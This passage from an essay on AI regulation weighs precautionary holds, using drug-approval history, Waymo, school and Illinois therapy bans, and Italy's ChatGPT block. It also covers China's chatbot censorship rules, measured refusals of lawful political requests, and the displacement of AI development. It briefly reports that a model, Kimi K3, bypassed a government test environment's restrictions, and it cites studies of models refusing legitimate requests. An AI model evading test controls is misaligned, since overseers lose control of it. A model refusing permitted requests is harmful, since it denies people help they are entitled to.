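A temporary hold for testing is different, because it has an end date or a condition for lifting it, and someone gathers evidence in the meantime. If nobody runs the tests, or officials ignore the results, the hold can turn into a freeze. A limit on frontier training differs from both, because it stops developers from building more capable models but lets people keep using existing ones. Its value depends mainly on what the unbuilt models would do, so we can learn little about it from the record of retinal software.

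### Why the cost is hard to see

The 20 patients whom the software misled could be identified from their medical records, and some might sue. Nobody could tell which 200 patients the software would have saved from blindness, because they would be mixed in with everyone else who lost their sight to diabetes. *Peltzman Revisited* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, describes people who die waiting for a good drug as lying in an "invisible graveyard", and argues that their invisibility biases decisions in favour of delay.

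Officials' incentives make the bias worse. According to Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, Alexander Schmidt, who ran the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the 1970s, complained that Congress had held countless hearings on drug approvals but none on a failure to approve a drug.

A ban can also push people towards untested substitutes. Mulligan (2021) points out in *Peltzman Revisited* that patients waiting for a drug or vaccine often turn to remedies outside the FDA's control. Some of those remedies are useless or dangerous, and a cost-benefit analysis that ignores them will underestimate the harm from delay.

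Some benefits are invisible because nobody has thought of them yet. In *The negative feedback loop that could 'doom' AI*, Pethokoukis discusses an essay by the law professor Eric Goldman, who argues that regulators in the mid-1990s could not foresee what people would do with the internet and mostly left it alone, whereas AI regulators are stepping in early. But the regulators of the 1990s couldn't foresee the internet's harms either. Such uncertainty seems a better argument for rules that are easy to reverse than for no rules.

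### Peltzman's study of drug regulation

The classic attempt to measure an unseen harm concerns thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, mostly outside the United States. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had blocked its sale there because she thought the testing was inadequate. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring manufacturers to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe, and by tightening control over trials.

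In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman studied how these changes had affected the number of new drugs. He used data from 1948 to 1962 to relate that number to demand for medicine, then predicted how many new drugs would have appeared after 1962 under the old rules. According to Mulligan, he estimated that the law had cut the number from 41 a year to 16.

Seidman gives Peltzman's figures for the yearly effect on consumers, who saved about $100 million on ineffective drugs but lost $300–400 million from having fewer new drugs and less information, and another $50 million from weaker competition. The net loss was $250–350 million a year, which Peltzman compared to a tax of 5–10% on prescriptions.

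Peltzman used the judgements of hospitals, state health programmes and the American Medical Association to check whether the missing drugs were useless ones, which the law was supposed to keep out. These judgements suggested that fewer than 10% of new drugs were ineffective, both before and after 1962.

A more serious criticism is that he blamed the law for the whole gap between his prediction and what happened. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, list several other possible causes. Companies may have used up the easiest discoveries. Thalidomide may have frightened doctors and manufacturers into caution whatever the law required. Advances in toxicology also made thorough testing more expensive.

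Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain, which did not require formal proof that a drug worked until 1971. The number of new drugs fell in Britain too, which seems to favour the explanations other than regulation. But much of the British decline was in drugs discovered in the United States, so American regulation could have caused some of it. When Grabowski and colleagues added five years of data to an earlier statistical model by Martin Baily, the estimated effect of regulation remained strong, while the effect of exhausted research opportunities disappeared. But the model can't separate the effect of the law from the effect of the fear that followed thalidomide, because both arrived at about the same time. The law probably reduced the number of new drugs, but by less than Peltzman thought.

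The FDA's officials objected to the whole exercise. One told a Senate hearing that he didn't know what dollar value to put on a child born without arms or legs. Seidman notes that they could have weighed the injuries drugs caused against the injuries delay caused, without putting a dollar value on either. The pharmacologist William Wardell did something close to this by comparing the drugs available in Britain and the United States, and concluded that Americans had lost more than they gained from their country's greater caution.

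Wardell had more influence on the FDA than Peltzman did, apparently because he could name particular drugs. Between 1968 and 1972 the agency had approved no new heart drugs, and its staff told Seidman that one very distrustful official had been able to block them. Managers then began to remove such bottlenecks, and by 1974 Wardell said the agency had improved markedly.

### When waiting is better

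Officials can use a simple rule to decide when a delay is worthwhile. Suppose a new use of AI has a probability p of being harmful. If it is harmful, it does h units of harm in its first year, after which the problem is obvious and officials withdraw it. If it is safe, it brings a benefit of b each year. Officials can adopt it now or wait a year while researchers test it.

The two choices differ only in the first year. Adopting now has an expected harm of p × h and an expected benefit of (1 − p) × b, so waiting is better when:

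p × h > (1 − p) × b

Suppose adoption causes harm h with probability p = 0.1 and otherwise brings a benefit b = 10. The expected benefit is then 9. If h = 50, the expected harm is 5, so adopting is better than waiting. If h = 1,000, the expected harm is 100, so waiting is better. The two choices are equal at h = 90.

This assumes that officials learn as much from a year of testing as they would from a year of use. If nobody runs tests, officials will know no more at the end of the year than at the start, and may extend the ban. The table shows expected benefit minus expected harm over ten years, with the same p and b.

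| Harm if the use is harmful (h) | Adopt now | Wait a year and test | Ban without testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 85 | 81 | 0 |
| 500 | 40 | 81 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −10 | 81 | 0 |

When h = 50, waiting a year is a mistake that loses only 4, while banning the use for the whole decade loses 85. The model leaves out the cost of the tests and the chance that they give the wrong answer, but it suggests that most of the damage from excessive caution comes from bans that nobody revisits.

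The answer changes if officials can't withdraw the use, for example because a developer has published a model that anyone can download and keep. If the model does 50 units of harm every year for ten years, h is effectively 500 rather than 50, and waiting becomes much better than adopting. If h were above 900 and no test were possible, even a permanent ban would be better than adoption.

Delay has irreversible effects too, since people who go blind while the ministry tests the retinal software don't get their sight back. But once the tests show the software is safe, the ministry can approve it and prevent further losses. Irreversibility favours waiting when the harm from releasing a technology would continue after officials discovered their mistake.

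### Driverless cars in California

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*. Three of the cars had entered a construction closure on 5 November, Associated Press reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), and another had apparently tried to get around a highway patrol traffic break.

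At first sight, the order looks like a freeze. Waymo calculates that its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles up to June 2026, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The company has an interest in this comparison, but it is better evidence than most corporate claims because it uses crash reports that federal rules require, Waymo publishes the data, and peer-reviewed journals have published the method.

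But the comparison covers only surface streets. Waymo leaves freeways out of the human benchmark and explains that its own freeway mileage is still limited. The 82% figure therefore can't show that keeping the cars off freeways causes injuries.

California had also tried milder measures. Waymo stopped its freeway service in May and recalled about 4,000 cars after 13 incidents in closed construction zones, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. Freeway rides resumed in late July, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, but the same fault came back.

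The restriction lasts until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem, so it is a pause for repairs rather than a freeze. The harm from the delay is probably modest, because many passengers can take a slower route in the same car. After the order, Waymo also suspended freeway rides outside California, which the state had not asked it to do. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

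California is not generally hostile to driverless cars either. In August the California Public Utilities Commission approved Waymo's safety plan for a larger service area (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). The state's new rules strengthen enforcement but also authorise driverless trucks and transit vehicles (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*).

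A ban on driverless cars would be much harder to defend on city streets than on freeways. If average human drivers replaced Waymo's cars on city streets, there would be about three more injury crashes per million miles, according to Waymo's figures. Waymo also cites a RAND Corporation study that compared deploying slightly safer cars early with waiting years for much safer ones, and its models showed that early deployment could prevent more harm. This argument doesn't yet apply to freeways, because nobody has shown that the cars are safer than human drivers there.

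### Schools in New York and Los Angeles

In September 2026, New York City's public schools paused the use of generative AI for one year for students up to eighth grade (about age 13). The pause affects about 600,000 children, two-thirds of the total (Gould, 2026, *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*). It exempts assistive technology for pupils with disabilities and those learning English. Older students have restricted access, and teachers can still use approved tools to plan lessons and translate materials, but not to grade work (Taitt, *No AI until high school*).

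Los Angeles announced a moratorium for students of all ages. Klein (2026), in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*, links the restrictions to growing concern that schools rely too much on technology.

Taitt reports that supporters of the New York policy argue that many AI learning programs have doubtful academic value and encourage pupils to rely on technology rather than think critically. Michael Mulgrew, president of the city's teachers' union, wants schools to avoid new products until someone has vetted them properly. These are reasons for a hold, but they are not measurements of how AI affects learning.

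That isn't enough evidence to call the New York policy a freeze. A critic would have to show that AI tools help younger pupils more than they harm them, and even then a one-year hold would delay that benefit by only a year. The argument that people harmed by delay are hard to identify is also weaker here than it is for drugs, because a child whose writing gets slightly worse because of a chatbot is as hard to identify as one who misses out on a good AI tutor.

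But the policy isn't a good test either. By stopping nearly all younger pupils from using AI at once, the city gives up the chance to compare similar schools with and without it. The city could instead choose 50 schools at random, let them use an approved AI tutor, and compare their results with those of 50 others at the end of the year. Without a comparison like this, it may have little more evidence when the pause ends than when it began, and extending the pause year after year would bring it closer to a freeze.

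### Italy's block on ChatGPT

Italy imposed an early national restriction on a chatbot. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, citing a data leak, a lack of age checks and the lack of a legal basis for training on personal information. OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy information, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data.

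In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the effect on programmers by comparing the output of more than 8,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub in Italy and other European countries. Italian programmers' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools to bypass internet blocks.

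Losing half of two days' output amounts to one working day per programmer, a real but small loss. Even this estimate may be too simple. In a later paper with a larger sample, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Kreitmeir and Raschky found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks.

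Programmers were only some of ChatGPT's users, and the block's privacy benefits are hard to compare with lines of code. The authority set conditions, OpenAI took steps to meet them, and the block ended within a month. It was a temporary hold, and the known harm is too small to justify calling it a freeze. If many people got around the block, it also protected privacy less than it appeared to.

### AI therapy in Illinois

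The Illinois law on AI therapy, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act of August 2025, is arguably a better example of a freeze. It bars companies from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work and some other support, but may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients.

Some evidence suggests that a therapy chatbot can help. In a 2025 trial at Dartmouth College, Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders either to use a chatbot called Therabot or to wait. After four weeks, depression symptoms had fallen by about half on average among Therabot users with depression, more than in the waiting group.

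The Therabot trial doesn't show that the products on sale in Illinois would have worked. The researchers had designed Therabot for treatment and monitored its conversations, and they compared it with a waiting list, which can make almost any kind of attention look useful. A badly designed chatbot could encourage a suicidal user, which is a severe and irreversible harm. Legislators had good reason not to let companies sell any chatbot as a therapist.

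However, the law has two features of a freeze. It has no approval process for companies to show that their chatbots are safe and effective, so even excellent trial results wouldn't lift the ban. It also leaves people free to discuss their problems with a general-purpose chatbot that doesn't claim to offer therapy. This is Mulligan's problem of substitutes, since some people who can't get a purpose-built product will use one that nobody has tested for treating depression.

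Whether the law is a freeze overall depends on how many people it protects from bad products and how many it deprives of good ones, and nobody has measured either number.

### Restrictions that leave frontier development alone

None of these four restrictions limits how capable an AI model developers may build. New York's schools can keep chatbots away from 600,000 pupils while the chatbots' makers train more powerful ones. The Illinois therapy law applies to what a company offers the public, so it doesn't cover models the company uses only for its own research. Italy's authority objected to OpenAI's use of personal data but set no limit on the abilities of OpenAI's next model.

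A country could ban AI from its classrooms, clinics and roads and still barely reduce the risk that its leading developer loses control of a model. Such bans lower developers' income, and a very broad ban could lower it enough to slow their research or persuade them to work elsewhere. But schools and therapy services are a small part of the market for general-purpose models.

The two kinds of restriction can merge if inspectors can't tell commercial use from secret training, as in the Centre for Future Generations' scenario Multipolar World. Better ways to check how large computing centres are used would make a broad ban on commercial AI less tempting.

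A limit on frontier training also causes invisible losses, such as medicines that a better model might have helped discover. The waiting rule applies here too, but the possible harm may be enormous and irreversible, so even a small p can justify a delay. People then disagree mostly about how large p is and whether developers would learn enough during the delay to make the next model safer.

### What defenders of precaution can reply

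The waiting rule assumes that a year of use reveals the harm and that officials can then withdraw the product. Defenders of precaution can reply that both assumptions are often false.

When a senator pressed Peltzman in 1973 about valuable drugs that Americans lacked, Peltzman's examples included practolol, a heart medicine already on sale in Britain. British doctors later discovered that practolol could damage patients' eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its manufacturer withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s, after several years on the market. Some Americans probably kept their sight because their regulator was slow, but nobody can identify them, just as nobody can identify the people harmed by delay.

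Withdrawal also gets harder with time. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that a technology is easiest to change when it is new, but its effects become clear only after people depend on it. A city that had replaced half its tutors with an AI system couldn't easily go back, even if test scores fell.

Finally, much of the evidence critics ask for exists only because regulators demand it. Before 1962, according to Seidman, much of the evidence the FDA received about new drugs amounted to testimonials. Manufacturers had a much stronger reason to run controlled trials once they couldn't sell a drug without them. A company that already sells an AI tutor to every school has little reason to pay for a study that might show the tutor doesn't work.

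These are good arguments for requiring tests before sale and long-term monitoring afterwards, but much weaker ones for a ban that no evidence can lift. Illinois could keep unproven chatbots off the market while still allowing supervised trials and publishing the standard a product would have to meet.

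## AI rules as instruments of state political control

The Illinois legislators who banned AI therapy were trying to protect patients, whether or not they succeeded. Officials present some other AI rules as safety measures, but those rules mainly benefit the people in office by protecting the government from its own public.

Ordinary content laws protect members of the public rather than the government. For example, a ban on child abuse material protects children, and a ban on AI-written investment scams protects savers. Even if badly drafted, these bans don't make it harder to remove a government.

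A simple test of a rule is whether it would still make sense if the opposition enforced it. Suppose the invented country's governing party bans chatbots from producing "content that undermines confidence in public institutions". It then loses an election, and the new ministers use the ban to stop chatbots from criticising their budget. The old ministers would probably call this censorship, but they would not object to the new government enforcing the ban on scams, because savers need protection whoever is in power.

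New ministers might like a ban as much as their predecessors did, so the test has to be whether the people who wrote a rule would accept it if their opponents were applying it. This test can also miss a neutrally worded rule that officials enforce only against their critics, so observers need to examine enforcement as well as the text.

### How China regulates chatbots

In 2023, seven Chinese central government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect that August. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and prohibits content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. It also covers discrimination, privacy and intellectual property.

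The clauses on discrimination and privacy easily pass the test, but the clause on the socialist system fails because an opposition that ended one-party rule would already have done what the clause forbids people to advocate.

A technical standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), turns these principles into numbers. It took effect in November 2025. Together, the measures and the standard set out roughly these steps for a company that wants to launch a chatbot:

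1. The company samples each source of training data and rejects any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy".
2. It builds a library of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and updates it every week.
3. It writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks. On a sample of at least 1,000, at least 90% of the model's answers must be free of all these risks.
4. It writes 500 questions that the model must refuse and 500 that it must answer. On samples of 300 from each set, the model must refuse at least 95% of the first and at most 5% of the second.
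5. It completes a security assessment and files its algorithm with the authorities.
6. After launch, it stops any illegal output it discovers, retrains the model and reports the problem.

The compliance firm Tech Jack Solutions notes that the standard is formally a recommendation. But its stated purposes include supporting registration, so companies have a strong reason to follow it. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* reports that 611 generative AI services and 306 apps had registered by November 2025.

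Most of the 31 risks would look familiar in Europe. They include nine kinds of discrimination, five commercial violations and seven violations of personal rights. Only three are plainly political: subversion, harm to national security or image, and separatism or social instability. But political content gets more attention than its share of the list. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, cite a report that about half of the questions models had to refuse concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. A related draft standard on training data, *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, includes censoring criticism of Party rule in its definition of safety, according to the introduction to the translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

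The trigger for step 5 also suggests that the authorities worry about AI's influence on the public. Article 17 requires the security assessment for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", regardless of how much physical harm they could cause. Article 2 exempts organisations that develop and use generative AI without offering it to the public. A company's in-house research model can therefore fall entirely outside the measures, as it could under the invented country's statute.

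The system includes a check on excessive censorship. A chatbot that refused every political question would fail step 4, because the questions it must answer cover China's political system and history. But the company can choose questions that are easy to answer in a way the Party would like.

The authorities have kept adding rules. From April to July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead regulator, ran a campaign in which companies improved their blocking of politically sensitive and pornographic material. Labels on AI-generated content became mandatory that September. The same month, a standards committee adopted a guide to handling security incidents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*. In May 2026 the CAC and other bodies issued guidelines on AI agents, which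 act with much less supervision than chatbots.

### What Chinese models refuse

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that censors had removed from social media. They asked most models each question in 100 separate conversations. When prompted in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time.

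Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Pan and Xu found that about 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for the American models whose accuracy they measured. The rate for BaiChuan and ChatGLM was about 8%, within the American models' range.

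Chinese training data probably explains part of the difference in refusals between Chinese and American models, since the models refused more often in Chinese than in English. But the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between countries. The gap between countries shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, so a general lack of ability is an unlikely explanation. Pan and Xu caution that they can't show that regulation caused the refusals. ChatGLM's low refusal rate might be because its version predates the 2023 measures, or because of its academic origins.

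Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the political setting more cleanly in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity and changed only the city names and the word for the government between settings. The table shows how often four Chinese and four American models refused the English versions.

| Request | Chinese models | American models |
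|---|---|---|
| Set in China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Set in a foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Set in a fictional place | 28.5% | 0.3% |
| Expresses a political opinion (all settings) | 32.6% | 0.5% |
| Organises other people (all settings) | 59.7% | 15.0% |

The Chinese models refused 54% of requests to organise people in support of the government, compared with 42% of requests merely to criticise it. For comparable non-political activities, organising raised refusals by only eight percentage points. This fits older research on Chinese social media, which found that censors often tolerated criticism but removed posts that could bring people together.

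A defender of the Chinese rules could argue that preventing unrest saves lives. That would be a good reason to refuse help with a riot, but a poor one to refuse help with a peaceful petition, especially one that supports the government.

The comparison between countries is less clear than it looks in the table. American models also refused far more often when the setting was China, perhaps because organising a petition there could endanger the user. Liu and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that the gap between Chinese and American models was wider for harmful political requests than for other harmful requests. The difference between requests set in China and abroad was about 42 points smaller when the prompts were in Chinese. This is partly because the models deflected in 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English, for instance by directing users to official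 channels.

Political refusals are rare in everyday use, and a model's overall refusal rate is a poor measure of political control because thousands of harmless questions can hide a consistent refusal to discuss one subject. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that DeepSeek refused 2.5% of English prompts, compared with 1.2% for GPT-5 and 3.9% for GPT-4.1, but DeepSeek's refusals mostly concerned topics such as freedom of speech in China. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), eight models from Chinese providers refused only 18 of 23,736 attempts at financial questions. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about the company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes Xi Jinping.

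### Whether the same regulators can prevent loss of control

The CAC also oversees work on the possibility that AI will escape human control. A safety framework released under its guidance in September 2024 said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. A 2025 version added preventing loss of control as a principle, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A report at the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, warned of risks to human survival, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

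In a July 2026 speech quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), Xi Jinping called for steps "to forestall loss of control". In November, China's economic planning agency, one of the seven bodies behind the 2023 measures, announced safety standards that would cover AI from development to deployment. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) notes that reports of the announcement gave no timetable.

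Later that month, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI whose goals threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and the essay doesn't call for slowing down.

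Rules against loss of control pass the opposition test, because any government would want its country's AI systems to stay under human control. The Party also has a selfish reason to want this, since an AI system that nobody controls won't obey the Party.

Many of the powers in China's chatbot rules would help with such risks. The authorities learn from registration who offers AI to the public. Article 19 of the 2023 measures requires companies to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors, and Article 21 allows the authorities to suspend a service.

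However, the current tests cover other things. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 offered a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city but refused the same help for Chinese cities. None of the 31 risks is about a model that evades its operators, so the list doesn't cover what happened in August 2026, when a later Moonshot model, Kimi K3, bypassed the restrictions of a British government test environment. The pass marks are also unsuitable, because a model can answer 5% of the questions it should refuse and still pass. That may be tolerable for insults but not for instructions for making a pathogen.

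The two jobs could also conflict. A safety regulator needs engineers to report embarrassing failures, but a rule against harming the nation's image may give them a reason to keep quiet. This problem is plausible but not documented. A separate institution might reduce it. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the China AI Safety and Development Association, which could work on frontier risks separately from the chatbot censors.

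So one regulator can probably both censor political content and prevent loss of control, but being good at the first is little evidence that it can do the second. Better evidence would be life-cycle standards that cover in-house models and test for dangerous abilities.

### The same test in the United States and Russia

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order lists diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. In December the White House budget office issued guidance on writing these principles into contracts and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

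The principle of truthfulness passes the test. The neutrality principle, as worded, also passes, because a Democratic president could enforce it against a model trained to favour Republican views. The named example fails, because a Democratic president would almost certainly remove or replace it.

The order is also much narrower than China's rules because it applies only to models that the government buys. A developer can sell a different model to everyone else. The order doesn't forbid models from criticising the president. The main danger is that officials could threaten the contract of a company whose model embarrasses them, because there is no agreed measure of neutrality. Companies might also give all their customers the government's version to avoid the cost of maintaining two. On present evidence, the order could be used for political control, but it isn't a clear case of it.

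Russia can get similar results from laws that aren't about AI. Since March 2022, Russians who spread what the authorities consider "false information" about the armed forces have faced up to 15 years in prison. This gives anyone who operates a chatbot there a reason to keep it from discussing the armed forces. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, very often refused to answer Russian-language questions about political figures. Some of the refusals in the study came from models that lacked information about the person, and the study can't show that the 2022 law caused the rest.

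| Rule | What it compels | What it leaves free | Would its authors accept it from opponents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's 2023 measures | Public AI services must avoid banned content; those that could influence opinion must register | AI that organisations develop and use without offering it to the public | The clauses on privacy and discrimination, yes; the political ones, no |
| US order of July 2025 | Vendors must supply the government with truthful, neutral models | Models for all other customers | The two principles, probably; the named example, no |
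| Russia's 2022 law | Everyone must avoid "false information" about the armed forces | How companies build models and how capable they make them | Probably not |

### Safety techniques in a censor's hands

Developers use alignment methods to make a model behave as someone intends. Ball and Hackemann argue that these methods work equally well for a censor. The methods differ in cost and in how deeply they change a model.

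Filtering the training data is expensive but has the deepest effect, because a model can't repeat facts it wasn't trained on unless someone supplies them later. Further training on approved answers costs less and changes how the model tends to respond. Hidden instructions and output filters are cheap and quick, but they don't change the model itself. Journalists at the *Financial Times* watched the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi and then replace it with a refusal, presumably because of an output filter.

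Companies can also align a model to serve a few powerful people without a government's involvement. Ball and Hackemann cite Elon Musk's changes to Grok, his company's model, after it gave answers he disliked. They define misuse as alignment that violates internationally recognised human rights or serves a few powerful actors at users' expense. That definition covers more than political control, since it includes a company that serves only its owner.

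Ball and Hackemann consider two opposing objections. One is that alignment research should stop, because adults can decide what to read and nobody expects Microsoft to inspect every document written in Word. They reply that badly aligned chatbots have reportedly driven people to suicide, and that models without safeguards would help criminals.

The other objection is that the danger is exaggerated. A government can censor AI by banning foreign models, as China has done, and democracies have courts and laws to prevent abuse. Ball and Hackemann answer that legal protection works only where the state is able and willing to enforce it. They say less about bans, but people in a country without foreign chatbots still want a chatbot, and alignment lets the government allow one that is both useful and loyal to the state.

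Ball and Hackemann recommend more transparency, independent tests for censorship, and competition between models. These measures would help most in countries where people can choose their chatbot. In China, the regulator can keep alternatives off the market, so independent tests may reveal censorship without giving users a way around it.

### How lost criticism makes control last

Authoritarian governments often tolerate some criticism because it helps them learn which local officials are corrupt and which policies have failed. Liu and colleagues argue that chatbots may remove more of this information than the older system did. The Chinese models they tested refused 42% of requests for help in criticising a government, even when the requests involved no organising. Three of the models could correctly identify such criticism as mobilising nobody 95% of the time, but their refusals didn't reflect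 that distinction.

Liu and colleagues can't determine why. One possibility is that companies expect more trouble for allowing too much than for blocking too much.

Suppose 1,000 people in a town with contaminated water ask a chatbot to help them write a complaint, and it refuses 42% of them. Some of those 420 people will write the letter themselves and others will give up, so the ministry will underestimate the problem. The same could happen to complaints about AI rules. If a software engineer can't get help writing a critique of the refusal tests, officials hear less about the harm those tests do and have less reason to change them.

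A chatbot's refusals are also hard to count because only the user sees them, whereas researchers can sometimes recover deleted posts. Pan and Xu add that people who know little about politics may not notice when an answer leaves something out.

Some effects could outlast the rules. Even after a company deletes a hidden instruction, which takes minutes, its training data would still lack the articles that people were afraid to write. Waight (2026) found that media coordinated by the Chinese state influence models through their training data, including models that the state doesn't regulate. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favorable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English.

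Still, Chinese officials have sources of bad news other than chatbots, including complaints, police reports and private surveys they commission. The *Qiushi* essay suggests that people inside the Party can discuss the dangers of AI quite openly. China's leaders may therefore hear much more about the risk of losing control of AI than about the harm done by their own censorship.

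## Development moving to military, state and offshore programmes

China's chatbot rules exempt organisations that use generative AI without offering it to the public. A company that dislikes the refusal tests could therefore withdraw its chatbot and move the same engineers to a system for the army. This would leave the regulator with one product fewer to oversee without reducing the amount of AI development in the country.

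This would be displacement. AI development can leave a regulator's reach by three routes.

| Route | What changes | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Legal exemption | The purpose of the work | A company turns a civilian project into a military one, which the law doesn't cover |
| Relocation | The place | A developer moves its training runs or its whole business to a country with laxer rules |
| Absorption | The employer | A state laboratory hires researchers whose company shrank because of the rules, and they continue their work there |

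A military programme that would have existed without the rules is not displacement, however dangerous it is.

### The exclusion in the EU AI Act

Recital 24 of the EU AI Act, part of its explanatory preamble, explicitly excludes from the Act AI systems supplied or used for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company does the work. The stated reasons are that national security is the sole responsibility of the member states, and that public international law is a better framework for regulating lethal force.

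Many AI systems have both military and civilian uses. Take software that finds vehicles in satellite images.

| What happens to the software | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| A company supplies it only to armed forces | No |
| The company supplies it to armed forces and police | Yes, and the company must make it comply, though the armed forces remain free to use it |
| An army's version helps a relief agency for a week after a flood | Yes, and the agency must make sure it complies |
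| An army buys a civilian version and uses it to choose targets | Not to that use |

The binding text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, limits the exclusion to systems supplied or used "exclusively" for these purposes. A frontier developer therefore can't escape the Act just by signing a contract with a defence ministry. If it also sells its model to European businesses, it keeps its duties for that model, and it would have to give up those customers to use the exclusion fully.

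The boundary is less clear for domestic security, because the Act covers policing but not national security. Software that tracks suspected terrorists could count as either. Verfassungsblog traces the exclusion to the final stage of negotiations. *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that the exclusion contravenes earlier EU case law and that a future ruling could narrow it. Unless that happens, a government that wants to keep a surveillance system out of the Act has some room to call it national security.

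### Borrowing the leakage rate

Climate economists have a measure for a similar problem. If a carbon tax cuts a country's emissions by 100 tonnes and causes emissions elsewhere to rise by 20, the leakage rate is 20%. For AI, the equivalent is:

leakage rate = rise in uncovered activity ÷ fall in covered activity

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, but a unit of AI development may not. So the calculation also needs a risk multiplier, m, which is the risk per unit in the uncovered programmes divided by the risk per unit in the covered ones. If covered activity falls by F units, each carrying one unit of risk, and the leakage rate is L, then:

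change in risk = F × (L × m − 1)

Suppose a rule removes 100 units of civilian development, each carrying one unit of risk, and 60 units reappear in military or foreign programmes at three times the risk per unit. The rule removes 100 units of risk and adds 180, so total risk rises by 80. The rule reduces total risk only if the share that reappears is less than 1/m, where m is the risk multiplier per unit. Here m is three, so the threshold is one-third.

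For comparison, Branger and Quirion (2014) reviewed economic models of climate policy and found an average leakage rate of about 14% for policies without a border tax on carbon. The table uses both that rate and the invented one, each with different multipliers.

| Risk multiplier (m) | Change in risk at 14% leakage | Change in risk at 60% leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −93 | −70 |
| 1 | −86 | −40 |
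| 3 | −58 | +80 |
| 10 | +40 | +500 |

The formula leaves out any safety improvement in the development that stays under the rule. If 300 units stay and each becomes 30% safer, that removes another 90 units of risk, and the rise of 80 becomes a fall of 10.

Counting growth that the rule didn't cause also overstates the leakage rate. If the military programmes would have grown by 50 of those 60 units anyway, leakage is only 10%, and the rule cuts risk by 70 before counting any safety improvements.

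The multiplier is the least reliable number in the calculation. Analysts can estimate a fall in civilian development from spending, hiring and chip purchases, and they can sometimes guess at the growth of secret programmes from budgets and electricity use. To estimate the multiplier, they would have to compare the chances of accidents that have never happened, and they can't visit some of the places involved. Yet a small change in the multiplier can reverse the result. At 60% leakage, the rule reduces risk by 10 if the multiplier is 1.5 but increases it by 20 if the multiplier is 2.

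### Do strict rules move developers?

The argument that strict civilian rules backfire through displacement has three premises:

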